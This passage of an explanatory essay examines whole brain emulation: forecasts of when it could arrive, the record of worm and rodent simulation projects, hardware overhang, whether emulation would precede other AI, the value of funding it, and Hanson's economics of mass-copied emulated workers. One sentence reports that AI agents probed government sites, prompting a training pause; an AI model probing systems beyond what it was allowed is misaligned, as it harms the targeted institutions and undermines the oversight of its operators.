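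Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses and that readers should take its predictions "with a great deal of salt", so the 2064 date deserves little weight. The model is useful because anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how the predictions change.

### More recent dates

Schons bases his schedule on interviews with experts and on technological trends. He thinks an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval zebrafish, could arrive within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, so his human estimate runs from the late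 2040s to about the end of the century.

That range contains the middle half of Sandberg's main result, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both forecasts depend heavily on expert judgement and Schons thanks Sandberg for help with the essay. Schons's mouse date also conflicts with his pessimism about recording whole mouse brains, unless modellers can infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules. He recognises this and calls the approach speculative. If it fails, so will his schedule for mice and the schedule for humans that depends on it.

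The 2026 memo accepts the mid-2040s as the earliest plausible date for a human brain emulation without help from far more capable AI. It adds that such forecasts generally refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds, with fixed synapses. An emulation that could work as an accountant and remember its clients would come later, and none of these forecasts gives a date for it.

Observers can check Schons's schedule along the way, which is an advantage over a single distant date. If nobody has a well-validated emulation of a fly or fish by the mid-2030s, the date for human emulation should be moved later. Success would be less informative, since a fish brain is small and transparent enough to record and a human brain is neither.

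### How earlier forecasts turned out

The roundworm should have been the easy case, because its wiring has been known since 1986. Two researchers modelled how it moves in 1991. Teams in Oregon and Japan announced more ambitious models in the late 1990s, but according to Asterisk, neither got past the early stages. A group at Hiroshima University got further in 2004, with a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head. The group did not know the electrical properties of the real connections, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response.

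The volunteer project OpenWorm grew out of the engineer Giovanni Idili's New Year's resolution, posted on Twitter in January 2010, to simulate the worm's whole brain. Five years later, its coordinator Stephen Larson told CNN that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent" of the way to its goal. The project produced a model combining the worm's wiring with ion channels and body mechanics, but Asterisk reported no substantial progress towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain in the ten years before 2025.

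David Dalrymple, then at MIT, made forecasts precise enough to score. In 2011 he expected to finish simulating the worm *C. elegans* in two or three years. According to the forum post *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, when asked for probabilities he gave 76% for a complete functional simulation of its nervous system by June 2014 and 99.8% (odds of about 500 to 1) by January 2020. No such simulation existed by either date.

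Dalrymple knew that the wiring alone would not be enough, and he planned to stimulate individual neurons in living worms thousands of times and record the effects. He seems to have misjudged whether the work would continue. He left the project in 2012 and later said that a million dollars of initial funding would have kept it going. His failed forecast is therefore better evidence that progress is hard to predict in a small field that depends on a few people and grants than that the worm can't be emulated. Prediction would probably be even harder for a human emulation costing tens of billions.

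Pessimists have no better record yet. In a 2011 review of worm research, a discouraged reviewer guessed that whole brain emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away, which nobody can check for a long time. The Asterisk essay, written by someone who works on worm simulation, argues that faster microscopes and better fluorescent markers have finally made the task possible. That may be right, but Dalrymple was also relying on a new technique, optogenetics, which controls neurons with light.

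The larger projects fell short despite their funding. Blue Brain began in 2005 to build a digital simulation of a rodent brain. It published partial models of the rat brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons. Schons puts this at less than a tenth of the whole, though his own estimate that a rat has three times as many neurons as a mouse implies about 2%. In 2013 the neuroscientist Henry Markram secured about a billion euros from the European Union for the Human Brain Project, which took over related goals and proposed to "simulate the human brain". The work did not produce a simulated human brain, and several of the original goals proved harder than expected, though Schons credits it with useful tools and data.

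The Human Brain Project's goals were vague as well as ambitious, so it is difficult to say exactly how far it fell short of them. Asterisk notes that many scientists considered the proposal unrealistic when Markram made it. Promises in a funding proposal are also partly a sales pitch, so the failure counts more against the project's leaders than against neuroscientists' ability to forecast.

Schons replies that the situation has changed, because there was not a single computational model of a worm when Blue Brain started, and researchers now have complete insect connectomes and several prototype brain models. He overstates the contrast, since the Hiroshima group had published its worm model the year before. The insect connectomes are a real advance, but they came from scanning, which has been the easiest part of the work to forecast. The worm projects lacked data on how living neurons behave,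 and such data are still scarce.

Given this record, a date for human emulation should carry error bars of several decades. Such a rough forecast may still be enough for planning. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for Scientific American, Horgan quotes Hanson as requiring only that the scenario have at least a one percent chance of happening. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to use forecasts of advanced AI to lay out scenarios, without settling on one date. The same advice suits emulation, provided the scenarios cover both sudden and gradual arrival.

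### Why it matters which input comes last

How suddenly emulation arrives depends largely on which of the three technologies is ready last. Suppose running one emulation costs $40,000 an hour today, which is within the 2026 memo's estimate of $20,000 to $80,000 for current chips. Suppose also that the price of computing halves every two years and that a skilled human worker costs $40 an hour.

| Years from now | Cost of running one emulation for an hour | Emulations that $40,000 an hour would run |
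|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | 1 |
| 10 | $1,250 | 32 |
| 20 | $39 | 1,024 |
| 30 | $1.22 | 32,768 |

If the scans and cell models were ready now, computing would still cost too much for emulations to be widely used. A government might run one for research or prestige, but employers would keep hiring people because it would take twenty years for an emulation to become cheaper than a worker. During that time, legislators could watch the first few emulations and debate what to allow.

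If the cell models took another 30 years, the first emulation would cost $1.22 an hour. The budget that would pay for one emulation today would then pay for more than 32,000, and any employer with access to the software could immediately undercut human wages. The computers to run them would already exist and be doing other work. Researchers call this accumulated surplus of computing power a hardware overhang.

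Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examines the claim that cheap computers as powerful as a brain will soon lead to human-level AI built from scratch. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises their answer. If hardware is the obstacle, the first such AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving while researchers search for the missing ideas, so they can run many copies as soon as they find those ideas. Shulman and Sandberg conclude that it is hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth.

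Sandberg applies the same reasoning to emulation, with neuroscience in place of software. He suggests working harder on scanning and neuroscience now, so that emulation arrives while computing power is still scarce. By this reasoning, slowing neuroscience to gain time to prepare would delay emulation but make its arrival more abrupt, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. Hanson's blog post *Bad Emulation Advance* also discusses the order in which the technologies develop.

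Sandberg's 2014 model estimates how many emulations a million dollars would run when the first one became possible, depending on which technology arrived last. When hardware came last, the result was between a thousandth of an emulation and one. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the most common results were below a thousand, but a quarter of the model's runs reached several billion or more. Sandberg questions how seriously to take those extreme cases, which mostly arise when brains prove unexpectedly simple to model and computing power has grown for a long time.

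Uncertainty about when emulation will arrive is therefore also uncertainty about how sudden the change will be. Schons allows that a human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later than he expects. If computing prices kept halving every two years, a 20-year delay would make each emulation about a thousand times cheaper on arrival, and a 50-year delay about 33 million times cheaper. Prices will probably not fall that steadily, but even a much slower decline would leave a large surplus of computing power.

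Emulation might not arrive gradually, even if hardware is the last requirement to be met. The first emulation would probably run inefficient software, and its makers would look for shortcuts that left the mind intact. According to a passage on the discussion page for Hanson's post *Emulations Go Foom*, they would easily find "several orders of magnitude" of savings at first, but further gains would then become scarce. In the example above, a thousandfold saving equals twenty years of falling prices. If programmers found it within a year or two, most of the preparation time would be lost.

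Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the runs in Sandberg's main version, but evidence since 2014 suggests that neuroscience is more likely to come last. Large data centres already hold as many chips as Schons thinks would be needed to emulate a human brain with very simple neurons, but nobody knows the update rules for any animal's brain. The main reason to doubt that neuroscience will come last is that emulation may require more detail. If a faithful emulation had to track the chemistry inside each synapse, it would need vastly more computing power, and hardware could again be the last to arrive. Sandberg's model suggests that emulation would probably never become feasible if it required detail at roughly the level of individual proteins.

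If neuroscience comes last, outsiders may get little warning from the research itself. Sandberg notes that a breakthrough could follow a long period in which most people had concluded that the field was making no progress. If hardware comes last, emulated mice and other small animals would show that the method works years before anyone could afford to run a human emulation.

Scanning could provide some warning either way. The 2026 memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, after at least one complete trial on a mouse. A project of that size would be hard to hide. But scanning would give no warning if researchers had already scanned human brains for medical purposes and only the update rules remained to be discovered.

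The order would also affect whose values the first emulations had. Sandberg points out that if scanning came last and remained expensive, a few scanned brains might serve as templates for many emulations. The choice of those brains would then influence the emulations' starting values more than any later policy on copying.

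## Whether emulations could come before other machine intelligence

To predict whether emulation will come first, forecasters need a date for other human-level AI as well as for emulation. If someone builds human-level AI from scratch in 2035, an emulation in 2050 comes second. Hanson's account of an emulated society depends on emulations arriving first and staying ahead for some time. Recent progress in AI bears more directly on this claim than on the other four in the chain.

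### Hanson's case for copying first

In 1994, Hanson expected computers to become powerful enough to emulate a brain before people understood intelligence well enough to design it, because designing it might be so hard. He acknowledged that software improves too. Programmers in 1994 could make much better use of a thirty-year-old computer than its first owners could. But nobody knew how good the brain's own software was. If it was very good, programmers might be unable to match it even with computers as powerful as a brain, but they could port the brain's software to a computer instead.

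He expected AI to improve in the meantime. Computers might beat people at many specific tasks, and people with machine assistants might produce many times as much as people without them. His argument requires only that human work remain hard to replace, so that losing a large share of workers would still mean losing a large share of output. An employer would then pay for an emulated lawyer.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson supports the premise that emulations could come first with an informal survey. He asked AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, and few had noticed any acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 400 years at 5% or 200 years at 10%. This estimate assumes a constant pace and relies on the researchers' judgement of the distance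 to a goal nobody has reached.

Other specialists were divided. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, polled people at a conference on machine intelligence about what the first human-level machine would be like. Of the 32 who answered, 8 expected an emulation, 12 a machine substantially inspired by biology and 12 something completely artificial. The result was statistically indistinguishable from an even three-way split, and the respondents' professional fields made no detectable difference. Only about four in ten attendees returned the form. Even so, three quarters of the respondents, who were interested enough in the subject to attend, thought some other route more likely than emulation.

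### What partial success would produce

The main objection to Hanson is that although intelligence is hard to design from scratch, a faithful copy of a brain would not be the next thing to arrive. Researchers working towards emulation would learn how brains do useful things, and AI developers could apply that knowledge long before anyone could reproduce a particular person. Bostrom raises a version of this objection, as he expects emulation research to spill over into brain-inspired AI. Salamon, presenting her joint work with Shulman, listed hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as three inputs to emulation. All three also speed up brain-like AI. She thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and the easiest of the three to fund further, but she did not know whether the money would help emulation or brain-like AI more.

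Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, explains that brain-inspired AI may be easier to develop than emulation because it requires a better understanding of general principles, while emulation requires more detailed knowledge of the brain. If a laboratory discovered how the brain turns a day's events into lasting memories, an AI company could try the principle at once and fill any gaps with its own algorithms. An emulation team would still have to find out how each type of cell contributes, then recover the state of those cells in one particular brain.

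Hanson gave little thought to half-finished emulations. He expected that most models that fell slightly short would go mad, for instance because they handled the hormonal control of emotion badly. A mad emulation could not work as a lawyer, but its vision or memory might still work well enough for a company that needed only that ability.

Missing data would push builders further in this direction. Where they cannot measure how a cell behaves, they could train the model until it performs well. That would make the system more capable, but it would also weaken the grounds for thinking it still works like the scanned person. If builders filled enough gaps this way, the result would be brain-inspired AI rather than an emulation.

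In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of a 2011 workshop on these questions, one participant argued that building a mind out of model neurons should be about as hard as building one out of transistors, so good models of neurons would give AI developers little help. Another answered that evolution had already optimised neurons for intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so researchers will probably be able to simulate the simpler parts before the whole.

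The record so far supports the sceptic. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, sorts twenty advances in machine learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. Two drew on it directly, the idea of a neural network and a 1989 design for recognising images. Five have a weak connection, and the other thirteen have none, including the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

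The memo uses this record to estimate how much an extra $100 million for emulation research would speed up AI. It puts neuroscience's share of AI progress at about 3%, and $100 million at about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, or roughly 0.8 days. With lower and higher guesses, the estimate ranges from 0.2 to 4 days. The author describes the appendices behind these figures as rough and mostly written by the AI model Claude.

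That estimate is reassuring about small grants but is weaker evidence about a serious attempt to put emulation first. Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. If the memo's arithmetic held at that scale, $10 billion would speed up AI by nearly three months and $50 billion by more than a year. The 3% also comes from a period when neuroscience was far from explaining how a brain learns. A project close to success would have produced much more knowledge that AI developers could use, so the risk of spillover grows with the chance that the project will work.

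### How far AI has come

Today's large AI models fall somewhere between the two sides of Hanson's comparison with porting. Developers trained them on enormous amounts of data instead of writing out their abilities as a programmer writes a tax program, and still cannot fully explain how the models work. Training therefore shares an advantage with porting, because it produces abilities without requiring a theory of them. Hanson may have been right that people cannot easily design a mind, but he may have overlooked training as a way around that difficulty.

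Progress has also been much faster than his survey implied. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, gives 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, and adds that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

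These results do not show that AI can replace a researcher. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Hanson's condition that human work remain hard to replace may therefore still hold in 2026, but it has to keep holding until someone can build an emulation.

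Forecasters disagree about how long that leaves. In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as the expected date of the first general AI system. The 2026 memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expects it in 2050. For superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, the median year is 2047. The study's definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

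The panel's forecast puts AI and emulation closer together in time than laboratory progress suggests. It implies roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) that AI will meet the standard by 2050. Schons's optimistic date for human emulation is about the same, the late 2040s, so emulation could come first if AI progress were slow and neuroscience went well. But his date is for a generic emulation, not a copy of a particular skilled worker. AI could also begin to undercut emulated workers before it could beat nearly every professional in every office occupation.

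Hanson still believed in 2024 that emulations would arrive before other forms of cheap AGI, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an online explainer. The word "cheap" matters because an AI that matched human workers but cost more would not affect their wages. So far, though, price is one of AI's advantages. By the 2026 memo's calculation, a current AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours at about $40,000 an hour. Writing a document is only part of most jobs, but emulations would have to become vastly cheaper to close a gap that large.

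### Emulation after advanced AI

Advanced AI might instead come first and help to build emulations. In her talk, Salamon raised a version of this in which a partly controlled AI develops emulation and emulated people then help to design more sophisticated AI.

The memo asks how long emulation would take if AI better than any human scientist arrived tomorrow. Such an AI could trace neurons, plan experiments and write software at little cost. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and for chemicals to soak into tissue. Three stages remain, and each must produce results before the next can usefully begin:

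1. **Finding the update rules.** Neurons grown in a dish for experiments take one to three months to mature. The AI could also simulate the molecules inside a synapse, but computers are slow at this. Simulating ten seconds of one chemical pathway in a single dendritic spine, a tiny bump where a neuron receives signals, took about ten days on one node of a supercomputer. A simulated measurement long enough to study learning would cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 in the laboratory. It would reveal more, however, and a clever AI might find much faster ways to run it.
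2. **Testing on a mouse.** The team would scan at least one whole mouse brain and run the model, to check that the scan captured the right information and that the update rules work. Each cycle of testing and redesign might take two months. A cautious team would go on to monkeys.
3. **Scanning a human.** Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however much equipment the team has. Finishing the scan in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes, four times as many as a one-year scan.

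The total comes to about six months if simulation can supply most of the update rules, every stage works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. According to the memo, more than a year is much more realistic. Checking how an emulation behaves over long periods would be especially hard because the team would have to run it through those periods, and the memo's forecast is that early emulations will run at most about five times faster than a living brain.

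The estimate assumes, among other things, that even a superhuman AI will not find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain. The author thinks this assumption is likely to hold but has not studied it closely. The estimate also assumes that whoever controls the AI wants emulations enough to pay for them. AI that was only as good as human scientists would take longer. Still, the estimate is months or years, whereas Schons's is decades. If it is even roughly right, the date of human emulation depends more on when advanced AI arrives than on the neuroscience trends that Schons and Sandberg tried to extrapolate.

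In this order of events, emulations would have trouble finding work. Running one would cost $40,000 an hour. At one to five times human speed, each hour of its thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, which the memo compares with $200 an hour for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The memo cites a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. One percent of them would run about 50 emulations.

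The memo concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI built for the purpose, even if programmers compress them. That is a strong claim, since the author could not work out how far compression might go. But cheaper chips would help AI too, and an AI does not have to reproduce everything a human brain does. If the memo is right, Hanson's reasoning about wages and copying would not apply, because employers would not want a million copies of a good accountant. People might still make emulations to escape death or to keep a particular person's judgement available, and the pressures on the emulations' values would then come from whoever paid for them.

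### What would have to happen for emulations to come first

A long halt in AI development is the most obvious way emulations could come first. On Schons's optimistic schedule, the halt would have to last more than twenty years, unless governments paid for a much faster emulation programme. It would also have to cover brain-inspired AI, or developers could use the results of emulation research to get around it. Yet it would have to permit the machine-learning tools used to trace neurons. A halt enforced by limiting the supply of chips would hold back emulation too, because emulations need a great many chips.

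Nothing so far comes close to a halt of that kind. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, but this was a single company's decision, and OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident of its safeguards. The memo puts the chance of a world that both agrees on a moratorium and has a real use for emulations at about 1%.

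AI could also stall by itself, and whether this would help emulation depends on the cause. If AI lacked some principle that the brain uses, neuroscientists might discover it on the way to emulation, and AI developers would probably use it first. Emulation would gain the most if intelligence depended on a mass of detail that researchers could copy but not summarise.

More funding might bring emulation sooner. The memo estimates that emulation itself receives a few tens of millions of dollars a year. According to the memo, spending on the scale of AI, in the hundreds of billions, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but is unlikely to happen before advanced AI arrives. Some of the money would also go into research that AI developers could use.

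Hanson's scenario requires more than emulations coming first. Eth points out that the cost of an emulation would then have to fall below human wages, and the economy would have to settle into a new pattern, before anyone built a competing kind of AI. Some of the emulations would be working to build such an AI. Salamon argues that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can do it faster, so she does not regard a world of emulations as stable. If emulations came two or three years before other AI, a few emulated scientists might become famous, but an emulated economy might not have time to develop.

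### Whether to speed up emulation research

Many people who thought about AI risk around 2010 wanted emulations to come first. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. The 2011 workshop nevertheless advised against speeding up the technology. Passages quoted in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* give a roughly 14% chance that things would go well if AI built from scratch came first, which is a strong reason to want an alternative. But the group expected work on emulation to bring some kind of superintelligent machine sooner, and thought having less time to prepare would make a good outcome less likely. In the discussion, one participant asked whether the same reasoning counted against speeding up AI built from scratch, and another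 agreed that it did.

According to Eth, Bostrom is even less favourable to emulation research. He considers brain-inspired AI the most dangerous of the three routes, because it would be as messy as a brain without reliably having human compassion. Emulation research also advances brain-inspired AI, so he suggests that even someone who thinks emulation is the safest route may do better to promote AI built from scratch. He also expects AI built from scratch to eventually be the most powerful kind, so if emulations came first, humanity would have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

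Eth answers that capable and ethical emulated people could make the second transition safer. He also proposes funding tools selectively, and favors nanoscale neural probes, which would be small enough to record what happens inside the cells of a living brain. He thinks that emulation is unlikely to succeed without them, and that brain-inspired AI is less likely to need them. Nobody has built such probes yet, and Sandberg and Bostrom propose in their roadmap to do without them by combining scans of dead tissue with experiments on living neurons.

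Eth concedes that the probes would also help brain-inspired AI in its race against AI built from scratch, but replies that speeding up a technology matters most when the race is close. Suppose brain-inspired AI is due in 2060, emulation in 2062 and AI built from scratch in 2080. Bringing emulation forward by five years would put it first, while doing the same for brain-inspired AI would not change the order, because it was already due 20 years before AI built from scratch. That was a reasonable picture in 2017, but if AI built from scratch is now far ahead, as the evidence of 2026 suggests, better probes would probably not change which comes first.

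Short AI timelines also revived interest in the idea. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023) aimed to examine whether a concerted effort could produce emulation soon enough to reduce the danger from AI. Its organisers named three conditions: AGI must not be extremely close, the effort must speed up emulation significantly, and it must not create other risks or ethical problems. The first condition looks less likely to hold than it did in 2023, and the spillover objection is relevant to the third.

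The 2026 memo tries to put a value on the research. It considers the case most favourable to emulation, in which the world halts AI development once AI is advanced enough to help build emulations. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and emulations take T months to build. Research done beforehand brings them forward by Δ months. It makes a difference only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed during the Δ months that it saved. For small Δ, the chance of that is about

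hΔe^(−hT)

Saving time makes little difference if the halt is very stable, because emulations arrive in time anyway, or if it is very fragile, because it collapses before they are ready even with the time saved. The expression is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The memo takes T to be 12 months and estimates that $100 million spent now would save only 0.3 months, because advanced AI would supersede most of the earlier research. The chance of making a difference is then at most 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

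Since the halt would probably not have the ideal length, the memo reduces this to 0.3%. It then multiplies that by the 1% chance of a moratorium in which emulations are useful, and by an assumed cut of ten percentage points in existential risk if they arrive in time. By this estimate, spending $100 million would reduce existential risk by about three in a million. The first $10 million is more cost-effective, since it saves about half as much time for a tenth of the money.

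All of these inputs are guesses, and raising the estimated chance of such a moratorium from 1% to 10% would make the result ten times as large. The calculation also counts only what emulations could do to reduce risk while advanced AI is arriving, not any part they might play later.

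## What an economy of copied workers would look like

Hanson's account of an economy with cheap emulations starts with an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. She hears from someone willing to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her husband and her paintings, while the copy would start from scratch. The lawyer might reasonably agree if she expects the copy to earn enough to find life worth living. The copy could even begin in debt for her own hardware, provided she could repay the loan and still be glad to exist.

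### How copying pushes wages down

An emulated lawyer has reason to keep agreeing to be copied as long as contract lawyers earn more than the minimum that makes a copy's life worth living. Each copy adds to the supply of legal work, so wages fall until they reach that minimum. Most emulated lawyers might refuse to work for so little, but wages would still fall, because a few willing lawyers can supply as many copies as clients will pay for.

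Hanson lists the parts of the final wage in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview. As a formula:

w = h + T/n + m

Here w is the wage for an hour's work, h is the cost of renting and running the computer for each hour worked, T is the cost of training one lawyer, n is the total hours that all her copies work, and m is the extra income needed to get two good candidates to compete for the job.

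In an invented example, human contract lawyers earn $100 an hour. An emulated lawyer costs $2 an hour to run, but she runs all day and works only eight hours, so each working hour costs $6. Training her costs $1 million, but 1,000 copies each work 10,000 hours, so training adds 10 cents an hour. If two emulated lawyers will each accept $1 an hour above these costs, the wage falls from $100 towards $7.10.

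The wage depends on how little the second lawyer would accept. If only one lawyer would accept $1 and the next wanted $30, the first lawyer's copies could agree to charge just under $36.10. Hanson expects some copy families to control their numbers centrally for this purpose.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimates that almost all emulations will earn at most about four times their hardware cost once laboratories have scanned 1,000 people for work and found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. In the example, where hardware costs $6 an hour, wages could reach $24 an hour, still less than a quarter of what human lawyers earned.

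Employers could save more by cutting the time off. If they started a copy from a saved state each morning and ended it after eight hours, the computer would cost $2 for each hour worked, and the wage could fall to $3.10. Hanson expects copies like these to do most of the work, although what they learn each day would be lost. This arrangement depends on workers' attitudes as well as on prices, because the workers would have to accept being ended.

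An emulation needs computer time and electricity to subsist. Beautiful virtual surroundings cost little compared with running the brain, so Hanson thinks that even the poorest emulations need not suffer hunger, illness or pain.

Other trades would follow more slowly. Where no emulation had the right training, lenders would pay to train one if they expected its wages to repay the loan. But people learn most jobs by working alongside others, and early emulations would lack good bodies. Hanson expects programmers to lose their jobs before janitors do.

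### Working at different speeds

Running a brain model twice as fast takes about twice the hardware, and Hanson expects this ratio to hold from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. An hour of thinking would cost about the same at any speed, so employers could choose the speed that suited each job. An emulation steering a supertanker could think slowly, while one controlling tiny, fast-moving machinery would have to think fast. A fast manager could also keep up with many slower subordinates.

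At a thousand times human speed, one calendar day lasts 2.7 subjective years, and an hour's drive feels like six weeks. Distance also limits conversation. If a reply must arrive within a tenth of a subjective second to feel immediate, the signal has a ten-thousandth of a real second to go there and back. Light travels only 30 kilometres in that time, so the speakers can be at most 15 kilometres apart, which is also Hanson's figure. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 15 metres.

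An emulation who thinks ten times faster than a colleague waits ten subjective minutes for each minute the colleague talks. Early on, nearly all colleagues and machines would move at human speed, so paying for faster hardware would often be a waste. Once enough emulations worked together, a whole community could speed up together and stop waiting for outsiders. Hanson expects speeds to cluster, with each cluster about eight times as fast as the one below it and perhaps in its own district of the city.

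He expects office workers to typically run at about a thousand times human speed. He argues that brains grow inflexible with experience, so a useful career lasts at most a few subjective centuries, and workers would want to finish it before the economy changed. If the economy doubled every month, a worker at that speed would experience about 83 subjective years during each doubling.

That choice of speed depends on Hanson's growth forecast and on emulations running much faster than the speeds initially predicted in the 2026 memo. The fall in wages does not depend on speed, because a thousand copies at human speed add as much labour as one copy running a thousand times faster.

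### How fast the economy might grow

Hanson bases his growth forecast partly on history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he describes world output since two million B.C. as a series of eras, each with its own steady doubling time. One version of his model adds up four exponential curves, including an extra one for the slow start of industry. The other, which he prefers, uses three and lets each take over from the last either suddenly or gradually. To forecast the next era, he assumes that growth will speed up by a factor similar to that of a past transition between eras.

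| Era | Doubling time, three curves | Doubling time, four curves |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Start of industry | No separate era | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next era | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | About 3 weeks to 4 years |

The two versions fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. But the next doubling time could be nine days or four years, depending on the version and on which past change one expects to repeat.

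Hanson gives a simpler calculation in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry, and the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so he infers that the next speedup should cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives roughly three weeks and three months. His range fits better with the 6.3-year doubling time in his preferred version, a pace the world economy has not reached. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* contrasts the long acceleration with stagnant recent growth and says it is unclear how much weight to give either.

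The series has 54 data points, but a forecast of the next change depends on the number of previous changes, and human economic history has two. Hanson gets a third by including the growth of animal brains. Most of the early output figures are population estimates, converted by assuming that people lived near subsistence.

Hanson also tested the method by fitting both versions to data up to 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred version predicted only 22-fold. He concludes that the method is worse at predicting dates than growth rates. In another version of the paper's abstract, he writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era.

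Other researchers model growth as accelerating continuously instead of dividing history into eras. Roodman (2026) fits such a model to world output, and it implies an explosion of growth, with a median year of 2047. In a comment on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he doubts that elaborate mathematics gives more insight than verbal argument when the data are so bad.

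Hanson's other argument for fast growth needs no ancient data. In Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his own blog, he notes that factories can already produce equipment equal to their own value in a few weeks to a few months. Growth is much slower than that because new equipment needs new workers, who take decades to raise and train. If factories could also make the workers, labour would no longer hold production back. Economists call the result an AK model:

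Y = AK, growth rate = sA − d

Output is proportional to capital, which now includes the computers that do the work. The growth rate of capital is the monthly output per unit of capital, multiplied by the share of output reinvested, minus the share of capital that wears out each month. Suppose that capital produces its own value each month, that owners reinvest 75% of output and that 5% of capital wears out. Capital then grows at 70% a month, compounded continuously, and doubles in about a month.

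This works only if mines, power stations and chip plants can expand as fast as ordinary factories, since the slowest necessary input would limit growth. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth. Their work supports Hanson's forecast of faster growth, but not a doubling time of a month. It also covers machines in general, not just brain emulations, and Hanson agrees that any substitute for nearly all workers would have the same effect.

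### Why a few copy families would do most of the work

Today the best contract lawyer in a city can serve only so many clients, so the second best still has plenty of work. Copying removes that limit. If one emulated lawyer does 2% more work per hour than another, her copies can charge slightly less for each contract, and when wages barely cover costs, the other lawyer cannot match the price. A lawyer with many copies also spreads the cost of her training over more hours of work. Clients would also know what to expect from her if they had already hired many of her copies.

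In 1994 Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. By 2016 he expected most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive families of copies. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his 2016 book, each family could have billions or even trillions of members. Pay per worker would be more equal than it is now, but families would differ enormously in size and total wealth.

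Hanson argues that delaying emulation would increase inequality. The first emulations would have a lead in experience and reputation. If politicians delayed emulation while computers kept improving, the first emulations could make more copies at once and run them faster, leaving fewer openings for latecomers.

Demand for variety would limit the concentration. Hanson concedes that a family of near-identical minds may do badly in work that needs creativity. Employers might then want several families on each research team, but this alone would not raise wages much. As long as two families could do each kind of work equally well, they would compete on price. Only someone with no close substitute, such as a novelist whose readers wanted only her books, could charge well above cost.

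### Human beings as owners

Few people could live on $7.10 an hour, let alone $3.10. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson explains why machines have not pushed wages that low so far. Cheaper machines take over some tasks but make the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages can rise. Once machines do most jobs, the effect of replacing workers can outweigh this benefit, and wages may fall as fast as computer prices. Some human work might survive, for instance if rich people wanted human servants.

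Most of the money would go to owners. Of the lawyer's $7.10, $6 pays for the computer and 10 cents repays whoever financed her training. A person who owned shares in such businesses could stop working and still grow richer. If the economy doubled every month, a $10,000 investment that kept pace would grow to about $41 million in a year. Emulations would own a growing share of the world's wealth, but Hanson expects total human wealth to rise quickly too.

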